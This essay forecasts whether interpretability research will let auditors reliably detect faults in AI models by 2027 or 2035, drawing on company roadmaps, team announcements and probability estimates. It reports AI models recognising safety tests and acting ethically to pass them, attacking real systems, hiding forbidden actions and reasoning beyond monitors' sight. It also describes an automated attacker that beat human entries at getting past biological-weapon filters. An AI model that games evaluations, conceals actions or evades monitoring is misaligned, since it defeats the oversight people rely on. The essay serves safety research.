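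Forecasts about a single paper are much easier to score. In May 2024, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published probabilities for ten things that Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders might do. Casper gave 80% to 99% to the three that were demonstrations, such as showing features that look meaningful or editing them to change a model's behaviour. The other seven were mostly practical uses, some of which had to beat existing methods. Casper gave these 25% or less, including 5% for finding and fixing a new fault that the autoencoder's training data did not represent.

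When the paper came out later that month, Casper judged that it had done the first three things and none of the other seven. His ten forecasts have an excellent Brier score of about 0.02. But his probabilities add up to 3.74 and only three of the things happened, so he expected slightly too much, even though he is a critic of this research.

One paper is little evidence, and Casper was scoring his own forecasts. It is also much easier to predict a paper's contents a few weeks ahead than the state of a field two years ahead. Still, the result fits the evidence from genomics. Casper could predict that Anthropic would find more features in a larger model, but he doubted that finding them would soon make the model easier to fix.

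### Anthropic's roadmap for 2026

Anthropic also publishes nearer-term goals, some of which are now due. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists safety goals with target dates, partly to get different departments to work together. Under the alignment goal for 1 October, as worded in May 2026, Anthropic would keep its public constitution for Claude up to date and systematically check its training data against it. It would also carry out regular alignment assessments that "incorporate findings from our interpretability research", and validate its methods on deliberately misaligned models.

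The company gave no probability for any single goal, but wrote that it would "hope and expect" to meet its goals on time or early. It also expected to have met most of them by the time AI could fully automate the work of large research teams, which it thought plausible as soon as early 2027.

The table shows the goals that Anthropic had reported on by 19 October 2026.

| Goal | Target date | Result |
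|---|---|---|
| Alignment, including interpretability findings | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired on 19 October |
| Red-teaming better than the company's bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | Met early |
| First phase of long-term security projects | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly" achieved after the delay |
| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Declared met on 8 July |

Anthropic met the interpretability part of the alignment goal, since all its recent system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) include interpretability evidence. But the goal only required the company to use interpretability and set no standard for how well the methods had to work, so an assessment could include interpretability findings and still miss most faults.

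Anthropic fell short elsewhere. It tested its arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data, because the checks had found nothing that its existing reviews were not already catching. Stopping may have been a sensible use of staff time, but Anthropic's update gives no figure for how often the checks missed problems.

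Anthropic retired the alignment goal while it considers which goals would be most effective, and has not yet replaced it with another dated goal. The company had promised to try not to weaken goals just because it couldn't carry them out. It gives other reasons for retiring this one, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a goal was badly designed or proved hard to meet.

The result for red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, was much clearer. Anthropic built an automated attacker and compared it with people who had entered its bug bounties, which pay for ways around the filters that block help with biological weapons. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the automated attacker beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It needed one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

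The 24 combinations are not independent tests, because they reuse the same questions on related filters. Anthropic also judged the result itself. Even so, this goal had many of the features that made AI researchers' forecasts too cautious. Anthropic could compare attacks directly, get results within days and automate most of the work.

Anthropic postponed the security goal by four and a half months because it moved the staff and money to another security project. It then reported prototypes of two systems, one that isolates important work from outside networks and one that checks whether outputs came from the right model. The first prototype mostly lacked the matching physical security.

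Four goals are too few for a base rate, and Anthropic judged for itself whether it had met them. The results do suggest that the parts of a plan where success can be defined and measured are easier to forecast, since Anthropic did best on those. It retired the goal that depended on knowing how well it can detect misalignment, and the 2027 interpretability goal depends on the same knowledge.

### Two interpretability teams change direction

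Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer AI models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained that they would instead work directly on problems important for the safety of future AI. They would measure their progress on "proxy tasks", tests with a clear result that stand in for the real goal.

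When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers found the pattern of activation associated with recognising a test and subtracted it while the model ran, and the rate rose to about 8%. They were able to discover that the original result was misleading without understanding most of the model.

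The team had also learned from its own mistakes with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them and judged them mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few features. But nobody knew how much that score had to improve for the autoencoders to be useful. The team had predicted that probes built from these features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. It learned far more from testing such predictions than from improving the reconstruction score. Nanda and colleagues still think sparse autoencoders can help researchers discover things they were not looking for.

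Anthropic's team described a similar change on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team said its main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and explaining how the parts interact, but over the past year it had moved towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It was now concentrating on detecting misalignment that models do not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

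### Lower expectations or new priorities

Google DeepMind's team changed direction partly because its expectations had fallen. Nanda and colleagues wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt "far out of reach", though they did not rule out that more ambitious work might succeed with enough time and money. They also pointed to new opportunities created by AI progress, and said their strongest argument was the promise of the new approach.

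Nanda had already become more pessimistic. In a summary of an interview with him, the podcaster Robert Wiblin described the most ambitious version of the research as "probably dead". Nanda helped to found the field and leads a team in it, so his pessimism deserves more weight than another confident forecast would.

Some readers of the team's announcement thought the team was giving up too soon. One of them argued that major scientific discoveries often come from curiosity, and that nobody could have predicted their uses. A different reader, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of open problems in AI safety, called the outcome entirely foreseeable. The first of these readers could be right that deep understanding is possible. But if nobody can predict how or when such discoveries will come, a forecast that depends on them should not have a near date.

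Lindsey attributes Anthropic's change mainly to new needs. Claude models have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic found this with Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. People have more reason to examine a model's activations if they can't learn as much from what it writes.

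A team close to fully understanding models would probably not have changed its priority, so the change is some evidence against rapid success at the older aim. It is weaker evidence about the 2027 goal, because reliable detection may not require full understanding. A doctor can use a blood test without explaining every chemical reaction in the body. The change could even make the 2027 goal more likely to be met by moving researchers from describing models to detecting misalignment.

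The two changes should also not count as independent judgements, because the teams follow each other's work closely and Google DeepMind's announcement used a project by Lindsey's team as its main example.

### The case that neural networks are easy to read

Not everyone in the field has become more cautious about full understanding. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence that made models seem hard to understand. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

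A neural network consists of many simple units called neurons. Early researchers found neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, most famously one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers then used sparse autoencoders to try to separate those concepts.

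Cammarata returned to InceptionV1, the image model behind much of this early evidence. People could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Ordinary design improvements, with no change in model size or training data, made 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He concluded that most of the apparent mixing came from design flaws and weak tools. Much of the rest came from neurons that had expanded from one concept to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself".

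He reports similar results for language models. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open model, about 90% of neurons had one main function and another 7% had two related functions, counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. The remaining 2% to 4% were unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

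If these results hold up, interpretability is much easier than most researchers thought. Cammarata helped discover the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, so he is arguing against his own earlier work. But he acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and whether weak responses count. His employer also benefits from the conclusion. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

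The blogger testingthewaters (2026) found the work convincing in many respects, but notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on models whose designs are secret. The blogger adds that this research was meant to explain harmful behaviour and anticipate it in unexpected situations.

Labelling neurons is a technical target whose practical purpose is to help find faults. Someone could know the main function of 97% of a model's neurons without knowing which combination of them leads the model to deceive a user. Similarly, geneticists had the human genome sequence years before they could identify which variants mattered for common diseases. Cammarata's results would be much stronger evidence that researchers will be able to detect faults reliably if auditors using his methods found hidden faults that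 other auditors missed.

### Turning the 2027 goal into a question

Nobody can score the phrase "reliably detect most model problems" as it stands. Suppose there are twenty equally common kinds of fault, and a method always finds eleven but never the other nine. That method reliably detects most problems, but if the nine include deception, it misses the fault that worries people most.

Even without that difficulty, "most" is a low standard for safety. The method in this example misses 45% of faults. If a model has a 10% chance of a dangerous motive, as in the previous section's example, a clean result from this method would lower that chance only to 4.8%.

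A version that people could settle might read as follows:

"By 31 December 2027, will auditors with access to models' internals pass this test? An evaluator independent of the developer assembles 100 versions of leading models, each with a different fault known to the evaluator but not to the auditors. The faults are of at least ten kinds, and at least half were not planted. To pass, the auditors must find at least 70 of the faults, report a fault in no more than 5 of 100 fault-free comparison models, and find at least 15 more faults than equally skilled auditors who see only the models' outputs."

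The last condition separates what interpretability contributes from what a good auditor contributes. Finding 70 of 100 faults would show with 95% confidence that the true detection rate was above 60%, if the faults were independent and typical of those that matter. Someone else could reasonably set the threshold at 60 or 90, but should choose it before seeing the results.

The hardest part would be collecting 50 natural faults. Researchers would have to confirm each one by other means, keep it secret from the auditors, and find or make a comparison model without it. If nobody runs the test by the end of 2027, we won't know whether auditors would have passed, so the question should state whether that counts as a failure. The estimates below are for whether auditors would pass if someone ran the test.

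Anthropic could also announce that it has met its own goal. That is a different event and much more likely, because the company would choose the faults, the threshold and the judge, as OpenAI did when it announced its automated research intern. An outsider who hears such an announcement in December 2027 should ask what the miss rate was and who measured it.

### An estimate for 2027 and for 2035

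Laplace's rule gives a starting estimate of the chance that interpretability researchers will achieve reliable detection. Amodei dates the first period of this research to 2014, when it concerned image models, and Anthropic began applying it to language models in 2021. Researchers have gone about 12 years without reliable detection if we count from 2014, or 5 if we count from 2021. After 12 years of failure, the rule puts the chance of success at 1/14 within one year and 9/22 within nine. After 5 years, the chances are 1/7 and 9/15.

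The rule gives young fields too high a chance of success, so the table includes a third calculation with Davidson's correction for hard problems. This calculation sets k to 61, a value from one of his invented examples, and counts 5 years of failure. It covers nine more years, to the end of 2035, which is a few months after the bet's last date.

| Step | By end of 2027 | By end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
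| Laplace's rule, 12 years of failure | 7% | 41% |
| Laplace's rule, 5 years of failure | 14% | 60% |
| Corrected rule, 5 years of failure | 1.5% | 12% |
| Average of the three | 8% | 38% |
| Average if each future year counts as two | 14% | 52% |
| After the weight given to Amodei's confidence | 14% | 56% |
| After the current evidence on detection | 5% | 46% |

Counting each future year as two roughly accounts for research done by AI. In METR's pilot, people who used a newer model needed about half the time to speed up a training script. Interpretability involves a lot of similar engineering, and AI agents can already label features and run audits. But agents have done badly at open-ended research, so doubling may be too much for the next year. By the early 2030s, AI could be doing most of the work, so doubling may be too little for those years.

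The next step is to adjust for the speaker's confidence. Amodei gave no probability for the 2027 goal, so that estimate stays the same. For the bet, suppose that "strongly" means 85% and that leaders of similar projects would on average say 75%. With a weight of 0.3, the formula from the earlier section raises the estimate from 52% to 56%. A weight of 0.5, which suited clinical investigators' forecasts of results, would raise it to 59%, and a weight of 0.1, which suited their forecasts of dates, would raise it to 53%. Amodei's confidence therefore affects the estimate much less than the choice of starting point does.

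The last row reflects how far current methods are from the goal. In the hardest game described in the previous section, auditors using Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoder found the hidden motive in at most 15% of attempts. In other tests, methods of this kind predicted changes in behaviour no better than the transcript alone. Nobody has published a large collection of natural faults. A year before the deadline, this evidence seems perhaps three times as likely if the field will miss the goal as if it will meet it, so the table divides the odds by three, which lowers the probability from 14% to 5%. The same evidence matters less for 2035 because researchers have time to improve their methods, so the table divides those odds by only 1.5.

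There is also evidence that models are getting harder to read. AI speeds up the development of new models as well as the research meant to understand them, so models may become harder to audit each year. When a model writes out less of its reasoning, auditors also have less text to use in checking an explanation of its activations.

Reliable detection also lacks most of the conditions that made other AI forecasts too cautious. No accepted score measures how well a method finds unknown faults. More computation improves reconstruction scores, but Bazzani and Mossing found that some measures of usefulness can get worse at the same time. Researchers usually learn that an audit missed something only when the model misbehaves. A single success is not enough because a method has to keep working on each new model.

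These numbers are uncertain, especially the later one. Using only the five-year history, doubling the future year and ignoring the current evidence gives the 2027 goal a 25% chance. Using only the corrected rule, without the doubling, and then dividing the odds by three gives 0.5%. Anywhere in this range, the goal will probably fail under a strict test. For 2035, the same two approaches give 75% and 8%, so reasonable people could disagree about whether Amodei will win his bet.

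### What should change the estimate

An estimate of the field's chance of success should change after an event that would be surprising if the field were going to fail, or surprising if it were going to succeed. Most announcements would be unsurprising either way, so they give little reason to change the estimate.

| Observation | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Auditors who do not know the faults find most of a varied set of natural ones | Large rise |
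| Auditors predict an incident from activations recorded during unrelated tasks | Large rise |
| A method that works on one model works on its successor with little adjustment | Moderate rise |
| Auditors with access to neurons or features beat those with only transcripts, and an outside group repeats the result | Moderate rise |
| Anthropic publishes a miss rate and a threshold for its 2027 goal | Small rise |
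| Reconstruction scores improve but audit results do not | Moderate fall |
| New models do more reasoning that they do not write down and current methods do not detect | Moderate fall |
| Anthropic changes "most" to "many", or "detect" to "help detect" | Moderate fall |
| A model does serious harm after an interpretability audit found nothing | Large fall |

A single audit of a real model can be informative. Suppose a good method finds 80% of serious faults and a poor one finds 15%. If auditors miss a serious fault, the odds that their method is good fall about fourfold (0.85 / 0.20). If they find one, the odds rise about fivefold (0.80 / 0.15).

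But outsiders won't hear about successful and failed audits equally often. A company may publish every fault its auditors find but never learn which ones they missed. A published success therefore justifies much less than a fivefold increase, unless the company said beforehand which audits it would report.

A case study that correctly explains one answer should hardly change the estimate. Researchers have already published many such studies, and would keep publishing them whether or not reliable detection was close.

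### How to act before the date

Decision-makers can't wait for Amodei's bet to be settled. When he made it, he thought AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. By his own dates, those systems might arrive three to nine years before there is a reliable way to examine them.

A company that plans to give a model control of important systems in 2028 should therefore expect to do so without reliable detection. It could instead wait until auditors reach an agreed miss rate in a test, so that its plan does not depend on the methods working by a set date. Until then, it can limit what the model can do, keep people in charge of important steps, and use several kinds of test that fail for different reasons.

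A low probability for 2027 is not a reason to stop funding interpretability. The research has already helped explain incidents and show when behavioural tests were misleading, and neither use required reliable detection. The best immediate investment may be building the collection of natural faults. Researchers could use it to test whether their methods work, and outside evaluators could use it to test other approaches.

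Decision-makers can also gain time by slowing AI development. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on risk prevention could keep up. Two months later, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) said that keeping control of a model depends partly on how well people can look inside it. It also announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026).

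The delay was mainly for better security and alignment, but such a pause could also help interpretability. By Laplace's rule, six weeks would add about one percentage point to the chance of reliable detection if the field is 12 years old, or about two if it is 5. Six weeks is short compared with the uncertainty about when interpretability will succeed, though Anthropic considers it very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

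In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and probably an international agreement. Lifland did not think researchers were only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with help from AI. Reaching that level of knowledge is harder than finding most faults, and the AI Futures Project has developed and promoted its own plans for a slowdown. But a decision-maker who accepts the 5% estimate for 2027 has a similar reason to plan for a delay lasting years, and to agree now on what evidence would end it.
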